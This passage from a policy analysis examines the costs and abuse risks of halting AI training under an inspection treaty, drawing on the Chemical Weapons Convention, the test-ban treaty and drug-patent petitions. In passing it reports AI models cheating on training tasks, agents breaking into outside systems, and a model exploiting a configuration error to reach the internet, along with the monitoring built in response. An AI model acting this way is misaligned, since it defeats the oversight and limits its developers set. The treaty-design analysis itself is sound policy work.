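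This estimate could be too low for the largest runs. At the same failure rate, a chip would fail every 15 minutes in a cluster of 100,000 and every three minutes in a cluster of 480,000. No run could reload from a stored checkpoint that often. Developers at this scale need software that lets most chips continue while a few recover, usually by copying the model's current state from healthy machines. Amazon says its version recovers in 1 minute 45 seconds instead of 15 minutes, and Nanos and colleagues confirmed that speed on a small cluster.

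However, this software does not help when every chip stops at once, because no healthy machines remain to copy from. The developer must then return to a stored checkpoint, which may be old because, as Nanos and colleagues note, the software allows developers to save less often. If the last checkpoint were 12 hours old, an abrupt halt would waste $23 million of work at the one-gigawatt site. Developers can lose more than 12 hours of work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model in February 2026 because the model had learned to cheat on its training tasks. Repeating three days of work on every chip at the one-gigawatt site would cost $138 million.

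A treaty can avoid almost all of this loss by giving the site time to save a checkpoint before it stops. The cost of any halt longer than a few hours is then almost entirely idle time, N × p × T × s. The treaty's drafters cannot control the price of chips or how many a developer uses, but they can limit the length of the halt and let the chips do other work.

### Halting one run, a cluster or customer service

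How much other work is available for the chips during a pause depends on how the developer normally uses them. Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on research computing went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic training data, and models the companies never released.

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
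|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, published their research spending when they listed on the stock exchange, but the figure for OpenAI is an earlier estimate. The shares for all three depend on assumptions about chip prices and efficiency. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The pattern is fairly consistent, but three companies are a small sample, and none of the figures covers 2026.

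If OpenAI had spread its research computing evenly over 2024, halting all of it for 204 hours would have wasted about $116 million, while halting only the final runs would have wasted about $12 million. The difference would be smaller during a final run, which may take up little of a company's computing over a year but most of one data centre while it lasts. In the scenario by Nanos and colleagues, a single run occupies 79% of the cluster.

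The figures are better evidence that a developer has plenty of other work for the chips. If about 90% of its research computing normally goes to something other than final runs, it probably has experiments waiting that could use the chips from a halted run. The share s might then be well below 1, provided that the rest of the cluster can keep running, the treaty allows the substitution, and inspectors can check that the new work is not the prohibited run under another name.

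Serving customers is a separate problem because it earns money every hour. In spring 2026, the analyst firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's annual recurring revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) at more than $25 billion. That revenue had nearly tripled in a quarter, so the figure may be well out of date. It works out at about $2.9 million an hour, so stopping all of Anthropic's services would put about $68 million of revenue at risk over 24 hours and about $580 million over 204 hours.

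Adding the rent for the chips to these sums would overstate the developer's loss, because the developer pays for the chips in order to earn the revenue. A training run earns nothing until the model is released, so the cost of the chips is a reasonable substitute for the value of the work. For service to customers, lost revenue minus any costs the company avoids is a better measure.

A freeze at one site would affect only the customers that site serves. Load-balancing software could send some of their requests to another data centre if it had spare chips. When chips are scarce, the developer might have to take them from research, which would protect its customers but set back another training run. Some of the loss could also continue after the freeze ends, since customers who depend on the service may move to a competitor.

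These figures support exempting computing that serves customers from a halt wherever inspectors can distinguish it from training. Scher and Thiergart's proposed limit on outgoing data would be compatible with this exemption.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. Most of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. No outside body ordered the pauses, but they are the closest available evidence of how a leading developer copes with a halt.

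OpenAI's first pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

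OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and that run did not start until 28 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued in the meantime. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued too.

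OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. Fortune quoted outside experts' estimate of $4 million to $15 million for the computing that OpenAI probably used to investigate the hack, but this did not cover the cost of the pause. OpenAI has not said how many chips stood idle or what work any others did instead, so nobody outside the company can apply the formula to the pause with any confidence.

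Meeting the conditions for restarting may have cost more than the pause itself. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the model use it monitors. At that rate, ten weeks of monitoring uses as much computing as two weeks of the monitored work. An inspection treaty that let work resume only under permanent new safeguards would impose a similar continuing cost, which the formula for a temporary halt does not include.

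Over the summer, Anthropic paused only its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models. An environment is a set of tasks and tools that a model practises with during training. The pause lasted several weeks and followed security tests in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic used the time to build software that detects attempts to break out of an environment. By 31 August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some of the riskiest environments were still paused pending review or better monitoring. It did not disclose what the pause cost.

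Anthropic had already imposed a different kind of freeze in April, when it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. The chips may have kept running. Engineers meanwhile rebuilt the software and checked the environments, finding problems in more than 10% of them. A similar ban on changes during an inspection could help preserve evidence without the full cost of idle chips.

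OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, although OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quoted the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models had both resumed. Neither report gives the cost of the pause.

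Eleven days is 264 hours, longer than the 204-hour halt in the examples above. A leading developer can evidently survive an interruption of that length, but an imposed freeze of the same length might cost it more.

### Why a chosen pause costs less

A company that pauses its own work can choose which work to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic focused their pauses on the training they considered risky and let other work continue. An inspector who does not know which run is suspect may have to stop the whole cluster. At the one-gigawatt site, a 204-hour pause would cost $78 million if the company could use 80% of the halted capacity for other work, but $392 million if it could use none.

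The company can also do useful work during the pause. OpenAI moved its safety research to the newly secured systems first, and Anthropic built monitoring tools that it would have needed anyway. Some of this was possible because employees could still change the systems, but during an inspection, a duty to preserve evidence could prevent engineers from repairing software or installing new equipment.

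A company that chooses when to pause can do so between two training runs, when fewer chips are busy, or wait until it has saved a checkpoint. Even when an incident forces it to act quickly, as in September, it can restart each piece of work as soon as that work is ready. In an imposed freeze, managers may not know whether the chips will be free for two days or nine, which would make it difficult to promise them to another team or rent them out. This uncertainty makes idle equipment more likely, and Uptime Institute's *How AI training choices affect infrastructure costs* (2026) notes that idle equipment raises the effective cost of each training run.

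A treaty can give an innocent developer some of the same advantages by allowing time to save a checkpoint, letting the chips do other work that inspectors can check, and setting a firm end date so that managers can plan. But the requesting state would still choose when to make its accusation, and could wait until its competitor had just begun its largest run.

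## Working out what a rival gains from a false request

A halt gives a developer's competitors time to catch up or pull further ahead, and perhaps some information about the developer's work. They don't receive the money the developer loses while its chips sit idle. The more competitors stand to gain, the stronger the safeguards against false requests need to be.

### How a state could misuse a request

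A request just before a release could be especially disruptive, because the developer would have little time to make up the lost days. If the request came earlier in a training run, the developer could still rent more chips or shorten a later stage.

A request could also coincide with a share sale. In November 2026, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 models shortly before its shares began trading, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* described the release as the momentum the company would have hoped for. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. If an accusation of a treaty breach had lowered the share price by 1%, Anthropic would have raised $813 million less, about twice the idle cost of a 204-hour halt at a one-gigawatt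 site.

A competitor might value such a disruption for its own sake. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported analysts' argument that it could be decisive for Anthropic to list before OpenAI, because investors might not have the appetite for two such large share sales at once.

A government has already halted a company's newest models at a sensitive moment, although not through an inspection treaty. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026, three days after the two models launched, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to them. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 After US Government Order* reports that officials were concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor, known software flaws that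 other public models could also find.

The order stopped access rather than training, and neither report suggests that a competitor was behind it. But the case shows how a narrow order can cause a broad halt. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone.

On the chemical treaty's timetable, one false request could stop work for up to 8.5 days. If a state made six in a row, each as soon as the previous halt ended, the developer could lose up to 51 days. A limit of one request per state each year would not prevent this if six allies took turns, and the abuse would be harder to recognise because each state would have made only one accusation.

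A company or intelligence service could also plant false evidence and let another state act on it. For example, it could fabricate a story about a hidden training run that resembles the doctor's report in the scenario from Tucker's workshop. The requesting state would sincerely believe the story, so an inquiry into its motives would find nothing wrong, and whoever planted the evidence would escape any penalty.

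Finally, a state might request an inspection more to gather information than to halt training. Inspectors could see how many chips a developer is using, how far a run has progressed and which training methods it uses. Even the first two facts would help a competitor time its own release. The state could learn these things through its observer, the final report or a leak.

### How much 8.5 days are worth

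Epoch AI has measured how long leading models stay ahead on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models held the top place in turn, for a median of about seven weeks. A delay of 8.5 days is 17% of seven weeks, and a halt lasting only the 84 hours that inspectors may spend on site would be 7%.

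By a rough comparison, a single request could use up a sixth of a model's time in the lead. The comparison is rough partly because a training halt of 8.5 days may not delay the release by the same amount. The developer might recover some of the time, or it might lose more if it missed a planned launch.

The index also counts any increase in the score as a change of leader. Epoch AI notes that some of these differences are within the margin of error, and that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted.

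A new leading model doesn't necessarily come from a new company either. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor, OpenAI's o1, led for another 98, so OpenAI was ahead for 194 days in a row. The same happened in 2025, when GPT-5 replaced o3-pro after 58 days and GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 after 61. Companies can stay ahead for much longer than their models do, so 8.5 days can be a smaller share of a company's lead than of a model's.

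The most important problem is that the seven-week figure describes a race within one country. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that the lead changed hands on a different index in November 2026, but there too one American company overtook another. An American company could not get its own government to request an international inspection of a competitor's site in the United States. It would need a foreign government's help, or the competitor would have to train its model abroad.

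For a contest between states, the gap between their best models is more relevant. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14. A delay of 8.5 days would close about 4% of the average gap. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. The same delay is 7% of that gap. A state so far behind would gain little from one request, although repeated requests could add up.

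Revenue gives a rough idea of what the time is worth in money. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reported, from the company's investor prospectus, that Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about $184 million a day, or $1.57 billion in 8.5 days.

Most of this revenue would continue during a delay to the next model, because customers could still use the current ones. If 5% of it went to a competitor instead, and the competitor kept half of that as profit after paying to serve the new customers, the competitor would gain about $39 million. Both figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. The gain would be about $8 million if 1% of the revenue moved, and $157 million if 20% did.

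There is some evidence that customers respond to the relative quality of models. Anthropic's prospectus says its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most capable ones. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz attributed the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to its models being weaker than its competitors'. He also mentioned complaints about data retention and a possible seasonal dip, so the quarter does not show how much revenue a short delay would shift.

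### Why the gain differs from the target's loss

The target's loss will often be larger than the rival's gain. When chips sit idle, the target loses money that nobody else gains. If customers leave, they may go to several competitors, so the company behind the request gets only some of them.

An accusation can also harm the target without bringing its rivals any business. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that government actions and attitudes towards it could cause lost revenue, disruption and damage to its reputation. Government contracts bring in under 2% of Anthropic's revenue, but the company says its dispute with the Pentagon could also affect commercial customers. A foreign government's claim that a company had broken an AI treaty might worry those customers too.

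But the rival's gain could be larger if a small lead grows over time. AI companies increasingly use their models to develop the next ones, so whoever gets a better model first may also improve faster. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this kind of self-improvement. If that is right, a week's delay could be worth far more than a week's revenue. A government might also value the delay for military reasons.

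Making a rival compensate the target for its losses may not deter false requests. If a halt costs the target $20 million but brings the rival $40 million, the rival could pay full compensation and still profit.

### The abuser's calculation

A false request pays when:

a(D + I) > qP + R

Here a is the chance that the request passes screening, D is the gain from delay, and I is the value of the information. For the rival's losses, q is the chance that someone discovers and proves the abuse, P is the penalty, and R is the expected loss from retaliation.

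Suppose, using invented figures, that a is 0.9, D is $40 million, I is $10 million, q is 0.1 and R is zero. The expected gain is 0.9 × $50 million = $45 million. The abuser has only a one-in-ten chance of paying the penalty, so the penalty has to exceed $450 million to deter it.

Each type of safeguard changes a different term. The table changes one term at a time and leaves the others at their original values:

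| Safeguard | Change | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | $450 million |
| Screening stops 70% of false requests | a falls to 0.3 | $150 million |
| The halt is shorter or stops less work | D falls to $10 million | $180 million |
| Managed access protects all secrets | I falls to zero | $360 million |
| An inquiry exposes half of all abuse | q rises to 0.5 | $90 million |
| There is a one-in-four chance of retaliation costing $80 million | R rises to $20 million | $250 million |

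Fines and forfeited deposits change P, while a limit on the number of requests restricts how often a state can collect the gain.

The safeguards are much more effective together. If a treaty achieved all of the first four improvements, the expected gain would be 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million, and the penalty would need to exceed only $6 million. Several moderately effective safeguards could therefore remove the need for a penalty so large that no state would agree to it.

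The formula assumes that the halt starts only after screening. If work stopped as soon as the request arrived, the rival would gain some time even from a request that the Executive Council rejected hours later.

Convincing false evidence changes two of the terms at once. It makes a request more likely to pass screening, and it lowers q by making the abuse harder to prove. If a planted tip reduced q from 0.1 to 0.01, the necessary penalty would rise from $450 million to $4.5 billion. Penalties are a poor defence against planted evidence, so screening and a short halt matter more.

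The company would receive most of the $40 million, but its government would pay the penalty. A small penalty would deter a government that considered only its own budget. But a government that believed slowing a foreign competitor served national security might value the delay at much more than the company's profit.

### What drug companies did with citizen petitions

Drug companies in the United States have had a similar opportunity to use a public procedure to delay competitors. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a generic, a cheaper copy of a brand-name drug, before anyone can sell it. In the 1970s, the agency created citizen petitions so that ordinary people could raise concerns about food and drugs. A brand-name company can file one arguing that a generic is unsafe or does not work in the same way. The FDA may delay approval while it considers the petition, and the company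 keeps selling its drug without that competition in the meantime.

Brand-name companies soon became the main filers of petitions, submitting 68% of them between 2001 and 2010. More than three quarters of their petitions targeted generics. The FDA denied 81% of petitions in that period.

Carrier and Minniti's *Citizen Petitions* (2016) covered 2011 to 2015 and found a higher denial rate, 92%, for petitions against generics awaiting approval. Petitions could still delay generics and burden the agency, as Carrier argued in *Five Actions to Stop Citizen Petition Abuse* (2018).

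A denial does not prove that the company acted in bad faith or that its petition caused a delay. The company may have had a sincere concern that the FDA rejected, and the FDA may have had other reasons for not yet approving the generic. But the companies had an obvious financial motive. Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games*, note that delaying a generic by even a few months can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in extra revenue. Consumers and government agencies ultimately pay for it. They concluded that petitions had become an important way for companies to delay competitors.

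A company can profit from a petition even if the agency rejects it, because it can gain a few months of sales while the agency prepares its answer. A freeze duty would give rivals the same incentive if work stopped on request and stayed stopped until inspectors cleared the site.

Congress responded in 2007 by adding section 505(q) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which bars the FDA from delaying a generic because of a petition unless it finds the delay necessary to protect public health. The agency originally had 180 days to decide on a petition, and Congress shortened this to 150 in 2012. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, legislators also wanted to make it easier to dispose of frivolous petitions. The FDA can deny a petition immediately if its main purpose is delay and it raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

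In the formula, the public-health test and the deadline reduce D, and immediate denial reduces a. None of these measures increases P, so a company that files a groundless petition still risks little beyond its legal fees.

The law does not seem to have solved the problem. Companies kept filing petitions that the FDA nearly always rejected, and in 2018 Carrier proposed five more remedies. Healthcare Brew (2023) reported that researchers at the Brookings Schaeffer Initiative on Health Policy still considered petitions a major cause of delay. But the law may have made each petition less profitable, which the denial rate does not measure.

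### Why states may behave differently

The petitions are good evidence that companies will use a cheap procedure when delay is valuable, but much weaker evidence about governments. A drug company can file its own petition and keep the profit, whereas an AI company would depend on a government to make the request, and that government has other interests in its relationship with the accused country, such as trade and security.

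Drug companies also have more to gain from each request. A brand-name company that delays the only generic keeps all the sales in the meantime, and the delay can last for months. An 8.5-day halt would slow one AI developer while several others continued to compete for its customers.

Another difference is that a generic manufacturer usually can't retaliate with a comparable petition, whereas the United States and China could each demand inspections of the other's data centres. If China answered half of all false American requests with one of its own, and each Chinese request cost American companies $80 million, R would be $40 million. In the example above, the penalty needed to deter the United States would then fall from $450 million to $50 million. A state with no AI industry would have much less to fear from a counter-request, and it could file on behalf of an ally that has one.

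A state that makes a false request under the Chemical Weapons Convention gains almost nothing from the delay it causes, so the absence of abuse under that treaty is weak evidence of how states would behave if a request could halt a training run.

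## Screening requests and limiting their number

A treaty can reduce what states gain from false requests by screening some out before any work halts and by limiting how many requests each state can make. The Chemical Weapons Convention screens requests lightly and sets no limit on their number. Negotiators adding a compulsory halt to an AI treaty would have to reconsider both choices.

### From the request to the vote

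Paragraph 8 of Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member request an inspection only "for the sole purpose" of resolving questions about possible violations. A request meant to slow a competitor is therefore unlawful, although its purpose would be hard to prove. Paragraph 9 forbids unfounded requests and requires the requesting state to stay within the scope of the convention and provide "all appropriate information" behind its concern.

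Under paragraphs 13 and 14, the Director-General then checks the request's form. The international lawyer Masahiko Asada lists the required contents in Thakur and Haru's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006): the state to be inspected and its point of entry, the size and type of the site, the observer's name, and the suspected violation, including the provisions at issue and the circumstances. If anything is missing, the Director-General helps the requesting state to add it. Nothing in these paragraphs requires the Director-General to check whether the information is true, or permits the rejection of a complete request because the evidence looks weak.

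Paragraph 15 gives the inspected state 12 hours' notice, and paragraph 16 lets the Executive Council follow the case but not delay the inspection. The Council can prevent the inspection only under paragraph 17, which gives it 12 hours to stop a request it considers "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the convention. It cannot stop a request because the evidence is weak, unless the evidence is so weak that the request counts as frivolous.

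The hypothetical case from Tucker's workshop shows how little the Council can do in 12 hours. The United States delivers its request at 7:45 a.m. and the Council meets at 1 p.m., which leaves six and three-quarter hours to hear the Director-General, debate and vote. In that time, members could notice that a request had nothing to do with chemical weapons, but they could hardly find out whether the worker who spoke to the American doctor exists. The Council can still find after the inspection that a request was abusive, but by then a halt to AI training would have done its damage.

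Stopping a request also takes a three-quarters majority of the Council's 41 members, or 31 votes. The requesting and inspected states cannot vote. If both sit on the Council, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members withhold their support. If only one of the two is a member, at least 10 must withhold it, and if neither is, at least 11.

Those nine to 11 members do not have to defend the request. The rule counts all members rather than those present, so a delegate who abstains or misses the meeting helps the requesting state as much as one who votes for it. A state with a doubtful case could benefit from filing it late on a Friday, when more delegates might miss the meeting. Asada concludes that an inspection would follow a request almost automatically.

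A state with enough allies on the Council could be certain that its request would go ahead. In Tucker's scenario the United States is on the Council and the accused state is not, so the request survives if ten other members decline to vote against it. The scenario uses the real Council of 2002, which included eight of America's NATO allies as well as Japan and South Korea. If those ten had refused to vote against the United States, the Council could not have blocked an American request, however weak.

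Many abusive requests could go ahead even if the requester had no loyal allies. Suppose each of 39 eligible members has an 80% chance of recognising an abusive request and voting against it, independently of the others. On average 31.2 members would vote against it, barely more than the 31 needed to block it, and 38% of abusive requests would go ahead. In the earlier example, cutting the chance of success from 90% to 38% would reduce the penalty needed to deter abuse from $450 million to $190 million. That is a useful reduction, but real delegates vote in blocs, so the outcome would depend largely on who was accusing whom.

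### How negotiators arrived at the red-light vote

In Geneva in 1984, US Vice-President George Bush presented a draft treaty that allowed inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal. Smithson, in *Still Rudderless*, her 1999 review of the convention's first two years, recalls that the proposal shocked other governments. Until then, arms control had relied on satellites and other national intelligence, and the United States and the Soviet Union did not begin even routine inspections of each other's missile sites until 1988.

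Britain proposed a milder procedure in 1989, in which a state could ask for an "ad hoc" inspection without accusing anyone of a violation. According to Asada, developing countries thought it too similar to a challenge inspection and did not want more visits to their factories. The negotiators dropped the idea, so a state that wants inspectors at an undeclared site has to voice suspicion of the host state, which causes diplomatic friction.

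In November 1991, governments still disagreed about how large the Executive Council should be and how it should make decisions. De Guttry's *The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* (1991), a paper for a workshop in Rome, lists proposals for a Council of between 15 and 35 members. The Soviet Union strongly preferred decisions by consensus, while the United States and other Western countries preferred majority votes. A compromise was emerging in which the Council would seek consensus for a set number of hours and then vote, perhaps requiring a two-thirds majority. De Guttry thought that deciding only by consensus would seriously weaken the Council.

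He was describing Council decisions in general, so this split is only a rough guide to what each government wanted for challenge requests. But under a consensus rule, an accused state with a single ally on the Council could have blocked any challenge inspection.

The 1992 text avoided that result by having the Council decide whether to stop an inspection instead of whether to approve it. This kept much of the automatic character of the American proposal but let the Council stop an inspection, only when opposition was overwhelming.

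The United States later added a stronger check in its 1998 law implementing the convention, which lets the President refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Smithson criticised the law for weakening the treaty, and Asada points out that the United States would break the convention if the President used this power. Governments with valuable secrets may likewise add their own veto in domestic law if they find a treaty's screening too weak. An AI treaty with a compulsory halt to training would give them an even stronger reason to do so.

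Debates after the treaty entered into force show most clearly who wanted more protection against abuse. In 2000, India compared a challenge inspection to entering someone else's house and warned against making it routine without dealing with possible abuse. China and other developing countries regarded it as a last resort, to be used only after a request for clarification had failed. Britain wanted inspections to become fairly frequent to deter violators. Asada thinks the developed countries read the text correctly on this point, because Article IX encourages states to seek clarification first but does not require it.

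### Approval votes in the test-ban treaty and the AI drafts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, uses a green-light vote. An inspection can proceed only if at least 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council vote for it within 96 hours. Twenty-two members can therefore block an inspection by voting against it, abstaining or being absent. Not voting helps the accused state under this treaty, whereas it helps the accuser under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

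A four-day delay would be a bigger problem for AI inspectors than it is for nuclear inspectors. Nuclear inspectors can look for aftershocks and radioactive gas days or weeks after an underground explosion, but an AI operator can delete a training log in minutes.

Scher and colleagues require the consensus of the Executive Council for an inspection, which is stricter than the test-ban vote. This rule is close to the opposite of the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled their inspections. Either of the council's two founding members, the United States and China, can block an inspection of its own data centres or a friendly country's without giving a reason.

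A related treaty text accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Under Article X of that treaty, an inspection needs only a majority of the council. In a council of two, a majority is both members, so each still has a veto, as under the consensus rule. In a council of three, two members can overrule the third, whereas under the consensus rule every new member adds another veto.

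Both drafts also require the inspected state and the requesting state to approve the inspectors. A state that lost the vote could therefore try to reject the team. The drafts provide for lists of approved inspectors, which would prevent this if states had to approve the lists in advance and could not strike names off once a request had arrived.

### Which abuses and violations each rule lets through

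No voting rule stops every false request and allows every honest one. The table shows where each is weakest:

| Voting rule | False request most likely to succeed | Violation most likely to escape inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention: 31 of 41 votes to stop | One from a state with nine to 11 reliable friends on the council | One so well hidden that no state makes a request |
| Test-ban treaty: 30 of 51 votes to approve | One from the leader of a large bloc | One by a state that can count on 22 friendly, undecided or absent members |
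| Scher and colleagues: consensus to approve | One against a third country that both the United States and China want to slow down | Any by the United States, China or a country that either protects |
| If Anyone Builds It: majority to approve | One against a state outside the majority bloc | One by a member of the majority bloc |

Suppose China falsely accuses an American developer under the consensus rule. The United States vetoes the inspection, and the developer keeps working. But China could use the same veto to block an inspection of its own secret data centre. If both governments wanted to slow a French developer, they could approve an inspection, and France would have no vote. The rule gives the most protection to the two countries with the greatest capacity to violate the agreement.

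Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by having the United States and China each run their own verification, using intelligence as well as all the information the agreement's technical body collects. They also allow any member with credible evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence to take "protective actions". These should normally begin with measures such as sanctions, but can extend to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware. The possibility of such actions makes the veto over inspections riskier. If China blocked a visit to a suspicious site, the United States might have to choose between tolerating the site and attacking it, when a few days of inspection could have resolved the suspicion.

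A red-light vote would avoid that deadlock but let most abusive requests through. The treaty could reduce this problem by holding separate votes on the inspection and the halt. The inspection and the duty to preserve records would take effect unless a large majority objected, while the compulsory halt would need a majority in favour. A rival with a weak case could then send inspectors but could not stop the training run, so it would lose most of what it stood to gain from delay. A real violator would have to keep its files and admit the team even if the council was divided.

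The council could decide on the halt while the inspectors were travelling. If the inspectors took as long as the Chemical Weapons Convention's timetable allows, the council would have 48 hours from the first notice until they reached the site, half the time the test-ban treaty gives its council to decide. If the inspectors arrived sooner, the halt would wait for the vote.

This solution needs a council with enough neutral members to vote when the requesting and inspected states cannot. Scher and colleagues' proposed council can invite other states to debate a case, but those states cannot vote. If drafters keep the council small, they could have a separate panel decide on halts.

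### How much evidence to require

A voting rule works better if the voters have evidence to judge. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no minimum standard of evidence, but the test-ban treaty restricts the kinds of evidence a state can use. A US commentary on the treaty, *Article IV*, explains that a request must rest on data from the treaty's own monitoring system, on "national technical means" such as a state's satellites and sensors, or on both.

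The monitoring system records seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive particles and gases. All members have access to the data, according to the treaty text published by the CTBTO (2023), the organisation preparing to implement it. A council member that doubts an accusation can therefore have its own scientists check the readings.

National technical means were more controversial. Some governments wanted to exclude them because only a few countries had advanced satellites, and those countries might use them selectively. The United States insisted on including them and prevailed. A similar argument is likely over AI, since the United States and China can watch foreign data centres far more closely than most other countries.

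In Tucker's scenario, the infrared images of night-time activity would satisfy the test-ban standard, but the doctor's conversation with a worker probably would not. Applying that standard to AI would exclude some of the most useful evidence. Satellites and power meters may show that a building is full of busy chips, but an engineer who works there can say what the chips are training. Scher and colleagues therefore rely heavily on whistleblowers and promise them protection from retaliation and asylum abroad.

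The draft requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities" before an inspection, and the companion text uses the same words. Neither inspection article defines "credible", so in practice the council would decide its meaning case by case. Requiring evidence from two independent sources, at least one of them outside the requesting state's control, would make the test firmer. Chip sales records or the technical body's monitoring would qualify.

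This would be a good defence against planted evidence, because whoever invented a witness would also have to falsify records held by someone else. It would also block an honest request that depended on one whistleblower, but that drawback is easier to accept if the stricter test applies only to the halt. A single credible witness would be enough to send inspectors and preserve the files, and the work would stop only if other evidence supported the witness's account.

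European agreements on military transparency suggest that the standard for requests should depend on how much harm a request can do. Asada notes that the Stockholm Document of 1986 required a state to give reasons when it asked to inspect another's military activities. By 1994 participating states had dropped the requirement, probably because inspections had become routine. They could do so safely because these short visits did not require the host to stop anything.

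Demanding more evidence may force a state to reveal how it obtained that evidence. Asada suggests that fear of exposing intelligence sources is one reason the United States has never requested a challenge inspection. Technical staff could examine the evidence in confidence and tell the council only whether it appears genuine and supports the accusation. The division for receiving intelligence in Scher and colleagues' technical body could do this.

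However, the draft requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If Japan submitted intelligence about a hidden Chinese data centre, China would be entitled to see it. The draft would need an exception that withholds evidence from the accused state until inspectors have secured the site.

Asking the accused state for an explanation is another inexpensive way to screen requests. The state has 48 hours to reply under the test-ban treaty, five days under the draft by Scher and colleagues, and ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. None of the three requires this step. An AI treaty could require a 48-hour exchange before any halt at a registered data centre, provided that the accused state had to preserve records from the moment it was asked. The treaty could let states skip the exchange for hidden sites.

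### Limits per country, per requester and per site

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not limit how many inspections a state can request or receive. Scher and colleagues would allow at most 20 a year on each member's territory. That limit is generous, given that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests a year under the entire chemical treaty, according to Robert Mathews's chapter in Thakur and Haru.

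If a treaty attached an 8.5-day halt to each inspection, 20 inspections could stop one site for 170 days, or almost half the year. At the one-gigawatt site in the earlier example, where each halt costs $392 million, the total would be $7.8 billion. The limit does not prevent a single state from making all 20 requests or directing them all at the same building.

A limit per country also treats very different countries alike. Twenty inspections might be too few to check every suspicious building in the United States, but far too many for a country with one large data centre.

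A violator could turn the limit to its advantage by asking friendly states to request inspections of its innocent sites until the year's allowance ran out. Such requests would not necessarily look suspicious, since Asada proposes that a state request an inspection of a friendly country to overcome governments' reluctance to use the procedure at all. A council that had to approve each inspection could reject these requests, but under a red-light vote a handful of friendly members could prevent it from doing so.

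The next table compares this limit with three alternatives. It assumes that six states work together against one site and that each halt lasts 8.5 days:

| Annual limit | Longest total halt at the site | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 20 inspections per inspected state | 170 days | Friendly requests can use up the allowance |
| One request per requesting state | 51 days | A larger group of allies can make more requests |
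| Two inspections per site | 17 days | A violator knows that the site is safe after the second |
| 204 hours of halt per site, with no limit on inspections | 8.5 days | Prohibited work can continue during later inspections |

The limit on hours is the most promising because it restricts the damage without restricting what inspectors can find out. Once a site had used its 204 hours, inspectors could still visit, copy records and limit outgoing data while the chips kept running. If they found a violation, the limit would no longer apply. The treaty would have to define a site by its entry in a public or confidential register. Otherwise a developer could describe all its data centres as one site with a single allowance.

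A limit per requester is still worth adding, because a state that wants to make repeated accusations would then have to persuade others to join in. Under the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm agreement, no state has to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one a year from the same state.

The Director-General could also reject a second request about the same site unless it contained new information. This would be a check of form, like the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, because staff would only have to compare the two requests, not judge whether either was true.

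### How the test-ban negotiators argued over a number

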